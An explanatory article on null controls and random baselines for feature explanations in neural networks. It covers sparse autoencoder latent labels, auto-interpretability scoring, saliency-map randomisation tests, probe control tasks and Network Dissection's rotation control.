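# Random baselines and null controls for feature explanations in neural networks

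## What a feature explanation claims and what a null control tests

A feature explanation is a short text that describes what one part of a neural network responds to or does, for example "this unit fires on legal terms". Researchers write these texts by hand or have a language model write them, then measure how well each text predicts the unit's activity. A null control checks that measurement by repeating the whole procedure with one essential ingredient randomized, such as the label or the network's weights, and everything else unchanged. If the score hardly changes, it was not evidence about that ingredient.

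*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) labels one latent of a small language model "Arabic script". A latent is one unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a sum of simpler pieces. Even this two-word label can imply three separate claims.

The prediction claim is that we can tell from the label when the latent fires. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the model's training text, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share is 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% at activations above 5. The latent also misses some Arabic text, including several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different latent fires instead.

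The learning claim is that the latent matches something the network acquired in training. Good prediction doesn't establish this. Arabic letters reach the model as distinctive tokens, so a pattern that separates them from other text might exist even in an untrained network. Bricken and colleagues warn that latents could in theory reflect the training data alone. They also found a very similar latent in a second model with a different random starting point (the two latents' activations correlate at 0.91), so the latent is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, both models processed the same text, so the match doesn't show how much comes from the text and how much from learning.

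The causal claim is that the latent drives the model's behaviour. To test it, the team set the latent to zero while the model ran, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens. Even a label that predicts firing perfectly does not establish this claim. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and "fires on full stops" fits both. Conversely, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent that makes a model produce words about reputation, although no simple description covers the text on which it fires.

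In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) distinguish information that a network encodes from information that it uses. Suppose a neuron's label is "years" and the model completes the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If the model uses the neuron to represent the year, replacing the neuron's value with the one it takes for a different year should change the answer to match. Observing when the neuron fires can't show whether the model uses it this way.

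### Neurons, directions and superposition

The output of a network layer on a given input is a list of numbers, the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$. A neuron is one coordinate of that vector, and its value is the neuron's activation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for layers where the architecture makes the coordinates special, usually by applying a nonlinear function to each one separately. In other layers, no single coordinate is special, because one could rotate the axes and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the network's output.

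A feature is a property of the input that the network is supposed to represent, usually as a direction in activation space, or a fixed pattern across many neurons. The term is hard to define, and Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They use the last one but admit that it is slightly circular. Under any of these definitions, calling something a feature suggests that the network represents it, and a null control often puts that in doubt. "Latent" is the safer word for a unit of an SAE, although many papers call those units features too.

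Individual neurons are hard to explain because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the model with the Arabic latent responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions can contain only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$.

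Superposition causes interference between features. In one of the toy models, training arranged five features in two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners lie 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully on, a reading along a neighbour's direction gives $\cos 72°$, about 0.31, when it should give zero. A threshold can remove an error of that size, but it stops working when several features are on at once and their errors add up. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning rarely active.

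### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE tries to undo this packing. Its encoder computes an activation for each latent $i$,

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a latent's decoder direction, and the $m$ directions together form the dictionary. There are usually many more latents than neurons: 4,096 for 512 in the case of the Arabic latent. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to minimise the loss

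$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert\Big].$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises activity, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between them. This version comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied SAEs to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because otherwise the SAE could lower it by shrinking every activation and stretching every direction to compensate, without changing the reconstruction. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

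The standard measure of reconstruction is explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{x}-\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]\rVert^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that does no better than the average activation vector.

The loss rewards any directions that rebuild the vectors sparsely, whether the vectors come from a trained network or an untrained one. No term in it depends on what the directions mean or on what the rest of the network does with $\mathbf{x}$. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a fundamental premise of the method, that good, sparse reconstruction will lead to the directions the model really uses. This premise is the same as the learning claim, and it needs separate evidence.

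Researchers can also use a decoder direction to steer the model. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, so that $\mathbf{x}$ becomes $\mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{d}$. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, engineers increased the activation of a latent labeled "Golden Gate Bridge", and the model's replies began to focus on the bridge.

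### How a label gets its score

An auto-interpretability score comes from a language model, the scorer, which is given the label but not the latent's activity. OpenAI introduced simulation, in which the scorer predicts how strongly the unit fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Paulo and colleagues added methods that need less compute, the most important of which are detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scorer reads a snippet and decides whether the latent fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, one or more tokens in each snippet are marked, and the scorer decides whether the latent fires on the marked tokens.

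This example uses an invented latent, labelled "words for going back to an earlier place or state", and ten invented snippets. The latent fires in five of them. The word marked for fuzzing is in bold. To simplify the arithmetic, simulation uses one number per snippet, for the word with the strongest activation.

| Snippet | True activation | Simulated activation | Detection: does it fire? | Fuzzing: is the mark right? |
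|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices should **return** to normal | 8 | 9 | yes | yes |
| We went **back** for the keys | 6 | 7 | yes | yes |
| The army **retreated** at dawn | 5 | 6 | yes | yes |
| Half of the patients **relapsed** | 3 | 5 | yes | yes |
| He plotted a linear **regression** | 2 | 0 | no (wrong) | no (wrong) |
| The soup needs more **salt** | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| Her brother **sings** bass | 0 | 0 | no | no |
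| She returned the **library** book | 0 | 6 | yes (wrong) | no |
| Rain fell on the **harbour** | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| Lunch costs **nine** euros | 0 | 0 | no | no |

Detection gives 8 out of 10, fuzzing 9 out of 10, and simulation a correlation of 0.82. Detection and fuzzing differ because of the library book example. The scorer wrongly predicts that the latent fires on "returned", but the fuzzing mark is on "library", so the mistake doesn't affect the fuzzing score. Paulo and colleagues note that a label that names the right tokens but misses the right contexts can score high on fuzzing and lower on detection, and they recommend using both.

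A scorer that guesses would average 5 out of 10 on detection and on fuzzing, and its simulated activations would have an average correlation of about zero with the real ones. Always answering "yes" also scores 5 out of 10, but only because half the snippets activate the latent. If one snippet in ten did, a scorer that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. Many papers therefore report the AUROC, the probability that the scorer ranks a random activating example above a random non-activating one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 regardless of the proportion of activating examples.

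Ten snippets are also too few, because random guessing gets eight or more right about one time in 18. Paulo and colleagues compare their methods on 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples per latent, where random guessing scores between 43% and 57% about 19 times in 20. They draw the activating examples evenly across the range of activation strengths, because labels based on only the strongest examples do worse on the weak ones.

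Simulation, detection and fuzzing test only the prediction claim. Paulo's team proposed intervention scoring to test the causal claim. The model writes some text normally and some while the researcher manipulates the latent. The score is how much more probability a language model assigns to the label after reading the text written during the manipulation than after reading the normal text.

### What a null control randomises

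A famous brain imaging study shows that an analysis can find something even where there is nothing to find. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what those people were feeling. A common form of analysis identified 16 of the 8,064 spots in the scan as active, but none remained after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

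*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis pipeline returns an explanation for a system that contains no relevant mechanism. The paper argues that a statistical correction cannot remove the hard cases in AI. A score may be far above guessing but no higher than the score the same pipeline gives on a randomised network. For many claims, researchers therefore have to compare the score with a random baseline measured by running the control, not with the 0.5 that guessing would get.

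To define a null control, a researcher chooses what to randomise, what to hold fixed, and which score to compare. For the Arabic latent, one could replace the label with one from another latent, hold the latent, the snippets and the scorer fixed, and compare detection scores. If the true label scored 0.90 and the replacement labels averaged 0.55, the label's own contribution would be 0.35, rather than the 0.40 suggested by comparison with guessing, which scores 0.50. Under the general rule in *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), the control should match the real procedure on everything else that could affect the score and remove only the identity of the thing under test. The researcher should also measure and report whatever the control fails to match.

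Five kinds of control cover most of the experiments on feature explanations.

| Control | What becomes random | What it can test | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels | Which label goes with which unit | Prediction: whether this label fits this unit | Learning |
| Random neurons or directions | The unit, which then gets a new label of its own | Learning, in part: whether the chosen units are easier to explain than arbitrary ones | Causal |
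| Random network weights | The network, with a new SAE and new labels | Learning: whether the score depends on training | Causal |
| Random dictionary parts | The SAE's encoder or decoder | Learning: whether the score depends on what the SAE learned from the network | Whether the network has such features at all |
| Random steering vectors | The vector added to the activations | Causal: whether the effect belongs to this direction | Prediction |

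The table describes each control as used with its usual score, and a different score can change what the control tests. For example, swapped labels test whether a label predicts when the latent fires if the score is based on detection, but whether it describes the latent's causal effect on the output if the score is based on intervention.

Label-swap controls and random-neuron controls are easy to confuse. Huang and colleagues pair existing explanations with randomly chosen neurons, which is a label swap because the explainer doesn't write new explanations for those neurons. In a random-neuron control, the explainer does write a new explanation, which may fit the random neuron well, so the comparison tests whether the original neuron differs from a random one.

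If labels for a network with random weights score as well as labels for the trained network, a label's predictive accuracy is weaker evidence that the trained network learned what the label describes. The labels may still be correct, since latents from both networks may fire exactly where their labels predict. What a control tests also depends on which trained weights it keeps. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) includes one control that redraws every weight and another that keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors through which tokens enter and leave the model. The second control preserves anything the model learned in its embeddings, so it can only test what the layers in between add.

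One null control randomizes part of the dictionary and leaves the trained network unchanged. Korznikov and colleagues freeze either the decoder directions or the encoder weights at random values and train the rest of the SAE as usual. If this SAE scores as well as a normal one, the network might still contain real features, but the score would not be evidence that the normal SAE had found them.

The hard part of designing a null control for steering is choosing what to hold fixed. A strong enough push in any direction can make a model's output trivially predictable, so Paulo and colleagues compare interventions only at equal strength, measured by how far the model's next-token probabilities shift. Giving two vectors the same length does not guarantee equal strength, and Eftekharizadeh recommends measuring the size of the edits each one actually makes. He also distinguishes random vectors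 that match the real vector only in geometry from vectors produced by the same fitting procedure on data with shuffled labels. The second kind is harder to beat because it keeps whatever the procedure itself contributes. If a real vector does no better than a shuffled-label vector, he calls the result "not established", because the model might still use the concept through a route the experiment did not alter.

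## Saliency maps and probes on randomised networks

Interpretability researchers first used null controls on two older kinds of explanation, saliency maps and probes. A saliency map is a picture of which parts of an input mattered to a network's decision, and a probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off the network's activations. In 2018 a team mostly at Google Brain compared saliency maps from trained networks with maps from networks whose weights or training labels were random. A year later two Stanford researchers trained probes on random answers.

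### Redrawing saliency maps with random weights

A saliency map gives each pixel of an image a score for its importance to the network's output, usually shown as a heatmap. The simplest one is the gradient. If $S(\mathbf{x})$ is the network's score for the class "cat" on image $\mathbf{x}$, the map is

$$E(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial \mathbf{x}},$$

which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps look noisy, so researchers proposed many variants that look cleaner. For most real networks nobody knows what the correct map is, and visual appeal often guided the choice between methods.

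Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on the network at all. They took Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and replaced the weights of its output layer with random numbers. They then randomised the next block of layers as well, and so on down to the input, recomputing the maps at each step. After 17 steps no trained weights remained. A map that shows what the network learned should change as the weights are randomised. If it stays the same, it is useless for debugging, because it would look no different if the network were broken.

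The team measured similarity in four ways. Two measures rank the pixels by importance and correlate the rankings, one using the signs of the scores and the other ignoring them. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. To calibrate the measures, the team compared random noise with the gradient maps of 50 images, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

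| Method | How it computes the map | What happened as the weights became random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the class score per small change in each pixel | The map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Regions of the last convolutional layer that raise the class score | The map changed |
| Gradient × input | The gradient times the pixel's value | The signs scrambled, but the object stayed visible |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients summed along a path from a blank image to the real one, times the pixel's value | The signs scrambled, but the object stayed visible |
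| Guided Backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | The map hardly changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM times Guided Backpropagation | The map hardly changed |

The mixed result for gradient × input and Integrated Gradients comes from multiplying by pixel values. In images of handwritten digits the background is zero, so the product is zero everywhere except on the digit, whatever the gradient is, and the map shows a digit even if the network has learned nothing. Guided Backpropagation failed more clearly. Adebayo and colleagues applied it to a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, and its map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network of the same design with entirely random weights.

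They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture and uses no network or training data. The results looked strikingly similar to the maps from some saliency methods, above all Guided Backpropagation and its variants. A very small network shows how this can happen. Suppose it slides one 3×3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel $p$ is then

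$$\sum_{q \in N(p)} a_q\,w_{q-p},$$

where $N(p)$ is the 3×3 block of positions centred on $p$, $w_{q-p}$ is the filter's weight at that offset from its centre, and $a_q$ is 1 if the ReLU at position $q$ is on and 0 if it is off. In a uniform region the pattern of ons and offs is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes and so does the gradient. The edge therefore appears in the map even if the filter is random.

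People tend to look at edges. Morcos and Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that saliency maps full of edges will match human expectations whether or not they reflect the model. They cite a 2017 experiment where saliency maps did not help people predict the answers of a network that answers questions about images, and a 2020 experiment where the maps helped only weakly.

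In their other control, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network on them until it exceeded 95% accuracy on the training set. The network could only have memorised the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, as did maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Guided Backpropagation maps changed too, but they still marked most of the digit as important, and someone looking at one alone could have taken it for a sensible explanation. This control is stricter than random weights in one respect, because the comparison network has also been trained and differs only in the labels it was given. Eftekharizadeh's shuffled-label steering vectors use the same idea.

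### Objections to the weight test

A saliency map can stay the same after a network is randomised even when the method depends on the network's weights. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute this to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. An untrained network may also respond mostly to the digit, and then the two maps agree even if the method is faithful.

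To separate the two cases, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the maps from trained and untrained networks ought to differ. One dataset placed two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from a fixed group of five classes determined the label. They fine-tuned a network on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network but both photographs for a random one, so it passed the test, as the plain gradient did. They accept that a method must depend on the model, but they suspect that most methods would pass a careful version of the test, in which case it couldn't show which method is better.

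*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) starts from a conflict between occlusion tests and weight randomisation, which rank saliency methods differently. In an occlusion test, the researcher blurs the regions that a map marks as most important and measures how fast the class score falls. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient on this test, as did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards through the network. Yet these methods did worse on weight randomisation. Binder and colleagues give two reasons to distrust the randomisation ranking rather than the occlusion ranking.

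The similarity measure is one of them. SSIM between two patches $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{2\mu_A\mu_B + C_1}{\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\mu$ is a patch's mean, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{AB}$ the covariance of the two patches, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. If the maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so the whole score is small. In this test a small score counts as success, so a method that outputs noise does extremely well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks do resemble noise, which gives gradient maps an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

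Their other reason is that randomisation from the top leaves the trained weights of the lower layers in place. The partly randomised network is $g(\phi(\mathbf{x}), \theta_R)$, where $\phi$ is the lower part with its trained weights and $g$ is the upper part with random weights $\theta_R$. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a patch of lake behind a fish, nothing built on $\phi$ can respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation.

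Large activations also survive. Suppose a neuron in the first random layer receives input from a strong group of neurons and a weak group, and every activation in the strong group is at least $K$ times any in the weak group. The new weights are random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that, when the strong group contributes a positive amount, the chance that the weak group contributes more is at most

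$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{weak}}}{n_{\text{strong}}}}\right),$$

where the two $n$s are the sizes of the groups. With equal groups and $K = 10$ this is about 3%. It rises to 25% if the weak group has a hundred times as many neurons. So the parts of the image that strongly activated the trained layers will probably still dominate the random layers above, and many explanation methods give larger scores to inputs that contribute more. The output can change completely while the bright regions of a faithful map stay roughly where they were.

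In some architectures, randomising a layer changes the output little. Residual networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one residual network, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful saliency map should then change little too, so a method could improve its score on the randomisation test only by becoming less faithful.

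Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map, but can't rank methods. They also cite an argument by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, that their method passes the test if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores.

The objection explains why a map may change too little when the lower layers keep their weights, but it doesn't explain the bone X-ray result, because that network had no trained layers left and so no learned activations to preserve.

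### Repairs, and how researchers use the test now

Binder and colleagues suggested three changes to the test: comparing maps only on the parts of the input to which the network responds, leaving out whatever passes through skip connections, or randomising from the bottom up so that strong learned activations disappear first. The first two need tailoring to each architecture, so the test loses its generality.

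Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two general repairs. Smooth MPRT (MPRT stands for model parameter randomisation test) averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that noise in the map counts for less. The gap between the best and worst methods then shrank a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Efficient MPRT drops similarity altogether. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes,

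$$\frac{\xi(\hat{\mathbf{e}})-\xi(\mathbf{e})}{\xi(\mathbf{e})},$$

where $\mathbf{e}$ is the original map, $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ the map for the random network, and $\xi$ the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. A positive result means that the map became less orderly along with the network.

Efficient MPRT ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient methods, the reverse of the 2018 order. Hedström and colleagues also included a map of random values, which should score lowest. The random map usually scored lower under Efficient MPRT than under the original test, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored slightly below it. In a separate reliability check across 16 settings, one of the two repaired tests always scored best, though often narrowly, and no score exceeded 0.74 out of 1. Every saliency method's maps changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so all the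 methods passed the yes-or-no version of the test.

That version is the one still accepted. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls both of the 2018 controls necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses weight randomisation only as a complementary diagnostic because of Binder's critique. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the cascading test but omits SSIM.

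The results of this test are still easy to overread. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a crop disease classifier, using 40 images of apple plants. With only the final classifier randomised, the rank correlation with the original maps was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. With the whole network randomised, it was 0.18 and 0.26. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test because low-level image structure determines much of its map. But the two methods' correlations are close when the whole network is random. They differ widely only while most trained layers are still in place, which is when Binder and colleagues expect a faithful, low-noise map to persist.

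### Probes and control tasks

Probing began as a way to study what language models learn about grammar. The researcher freezes a trained network, takes the vector it computes for each word in a sentence, and trains a probe to predict, say, the word's part of speech. High accuracy could mean that the network represents parts of speech, but it could also mean that the probe learned them during its own training. If the vectors preserve the identity of each word, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn almost any labelling of the words.

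Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving probes a labelling that no network could have learned from language. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew one of the 45 tags at random for each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary, and every occurrence of the word kept that tag. "Dog" might always be a preposition. A probe can do well only by recognising the word from its vector and memorising the arbitrary tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

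$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. All figures are percentages, and selectivity is in percentage points.

| Part-of-speech probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
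| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes perform almost equally well on the real task. On the control task, the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the arbitrary tags nearly as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting it to 10 units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12 points on the control task. Dropout, then the most common way to restrain probes, didn't help here. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the large probe did slightly better on random rules (93.0%) than on English grammar (92.3%).

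Low selectivity doesn't prove that the information is missing. The large probe may be using the same grammatical information as the linear one, but its high accuracy isn't evidence of this, because it would have been high even if the probe weren't using that information.

The choice of control greatly affects the result. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives a word the same tag every time it appears, although a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb.

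The ideal solution to a control task is therefore pure memorisation, which is not how anyone tags real text. Selectivity can also be negative for reasons that have little to do with the network. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked selectivity through the training of two small language models and found it negative at every checkpoint for two measures of sentence structure, because word identity was easier to decode than syntax. Selectivity on both measures still rose steadily during training, so its trend was informative even though its level was not.

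Later work designs the control around the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat it, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

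### Probes on untrained encoders

Control tasks randomise the answers a probe is trained to predict, but probing researchers had also randomised the network. In 2018, Zhang and Bowman found that part-of-speech probes performed almost as well on an untrained encoder (the part of a model that combines words in context) as on a trained one. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison using an encoder with random weights that still received ELMo's trained word vectors as input.

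| Representation | Part-of-speech accuracy (linear probe) | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Dependency accuracy (bilinear probe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 79.9 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 84.5 |

ELMo's second layer leads the untrained encoder by only 0.3 points in part-of-speech accuracy, but the other columns show clearer differences. Random tags are easiest to memorise from the untrained encoder, which suggests that its probe relies on word identity, whereas a probe on ELMo's second layer has less access to word identity and must get its accuracy from something else. The trained layers lead by 5 to 10 points on grammatical dependencies, which involve relations between words. Zhang and Bowman also found that the trained encoder did clearly better when the probe had fewer training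 examples.

The two encoders therefore tied on part-of-speech accuracy because a probe can reach that score from the words alone. The tie also does not show what training the word vectors contributes, since both encoders used trained ones. For the same reason, Heap and colleagues' control that keeps a model's trained embeddings cannot show what training those embeddings contributes.

### Decodable properties that a network does not need

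Even a selective probe on a trained network does not test the causal claim that the network uses the property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a chosen property could not help, and then probed for that property. For the tense experiment, they kept only the roughly 70,000 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not distinguish one answer from another.

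A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For a network of the same design trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs, the accuracy was 82.9%. Results were similar for whether the subject and object were singular or plural. The probe can't have done this by memorising words, because the words that carried the property in its test set did not appear in its training set.

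Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained a comparable network on the full dataset with random initial word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random initial vectors, networks trained on past-tense pairs encoded tense about as well as networks trained on ordinary pairs.

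To make sure the property was useless, the researchers used an artificial task. The task was to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and they inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings as noise. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden layers retained less of this information, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks retain information they don't need.

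By 2021, researchers had good reason to treat both a plausible explanation and a decodable property as weak evidence. A convincing heatmap may only trace the edges in a photograph, and an accurate probe may have learned the task on its own or found something the network never uses. Text labels for neurons and SAE latents can have both problems, because people judge the labels by how sensible they sound, and automated scores measure how well they predict activations.

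## Labels for neurons in image models

Researchers first labelled neurons in image networks by looking at the pictures that activated each neuron most. If the pictures had something in common, such as wheels or dog faces, they used that as the label. This makes sense only if neurons are meaningful units. To check, one can apply the same method to a random direction, which is a random weighted mix of all the neurons in a layer.

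### Single neurons and random directions

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compares individual neurons with random vectors. Let $\phi(\mathbf{x})$ be a layer's activation vector for image $\mathbf{x}$. For neuron $i$, the paper selects the held-out images with the largest $\phi(\mathbf{x}) \cdot \mathbf{e}_i$, where $\mathbf{e}_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. For the control, it replaces $\mathbf{e}_i$ with a random vector $\mathbf{v}$.

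In a network that reads handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a diagonal straight stroke, and the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet, which classifies photographs, gave similar results. The paper concludes that there is no distinction between single neurons and random mixes of them, and that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole.

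The evidence for this was a few rows of pictures, judged by eye, with no count of how often each kind of direction gave a coherent row. Top images are also an easy test to pass, because a trained network tends to place similar images near each other in activation space, so the images furthest along almost any direction will often resemble each other. A direction can pass this test and still respond to many unrelated things at lower activations.

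### Network Dissection and the rotation control

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgement by eye with a count. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them accurate to the pixel. A neuron in a convolutional layer has an activation at every position in the image, so its output is a coarse map. For each neuron $k$, the method finds the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It then enlarges the map to the size of the image, marks the region $M_k(\mathbf{x})$ above the threshold, and compares it with the region $L_c(\mathbf{x})$ that carries the label $c$. The score is intersection over union,

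$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}.$$

Each neuron gets the label of its best-matching concept and counts as a detector if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. The layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

A neuron that fired on 0.5% of positions regardless of the concept would have an IoU of at most 0.005. The threshold of 0.04 is well above that, even though two regions of equal size pass it if they share only about 8% of their area. The larger concern is that each neuron is labelled with the best match among 1,197 concepts, so some neurons will match one by luck. A control that labels random directions from the same concepts can measure how much this matters.

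For that control, Bau and colleagues took the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, which has 256 neurons, and multiplied its activation vector by a random rotation matrix $Q$. Each new coordinate is a random mix of the 256 neurons. If $f$ is the network up to this layer and $g$ is the rest, then

$$g(Q^{\top} Q f(\mathbf{x})) = g(f(\mathbf{x})),$$

because $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity. A network that undoes the rotation before its next layer therefore gives exactly the same answers as the original. The information in the layer is also unchanged, so any difference in the number of detectors must come from the choice of axes.

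The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. The team also applied partial rotations, and the count fell as the rotation grew. The longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeats the full rotation ten times on each of two more AlexNets, and the count drops in both. It also reports that after the upper layers were retrained, accuracy was 51.7% with rotated activations and 51.9% with the original ones, so a network can use the rotated layer about equally well.

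The journal version also helps explain the conflict with Szegedy's result. In the rotated layer, the top images for the best "head" direction looked highly consistent, but the direction's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single neuron. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images that activate parts of a network, similarly claims that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

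The rotation result is good evidence that neurons in these layers are better units to label than random directions. It is weaker evidence about any particular label, because the count on axes with no special role in the network was still about a fifth of the original. The control also cannot show that the rotated layer lacks a concept, since combinations of its coordinates recover every original neuron.

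The advantage of neurons also depends on how the network was trained. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets a network easily rotate its axes as it learns.

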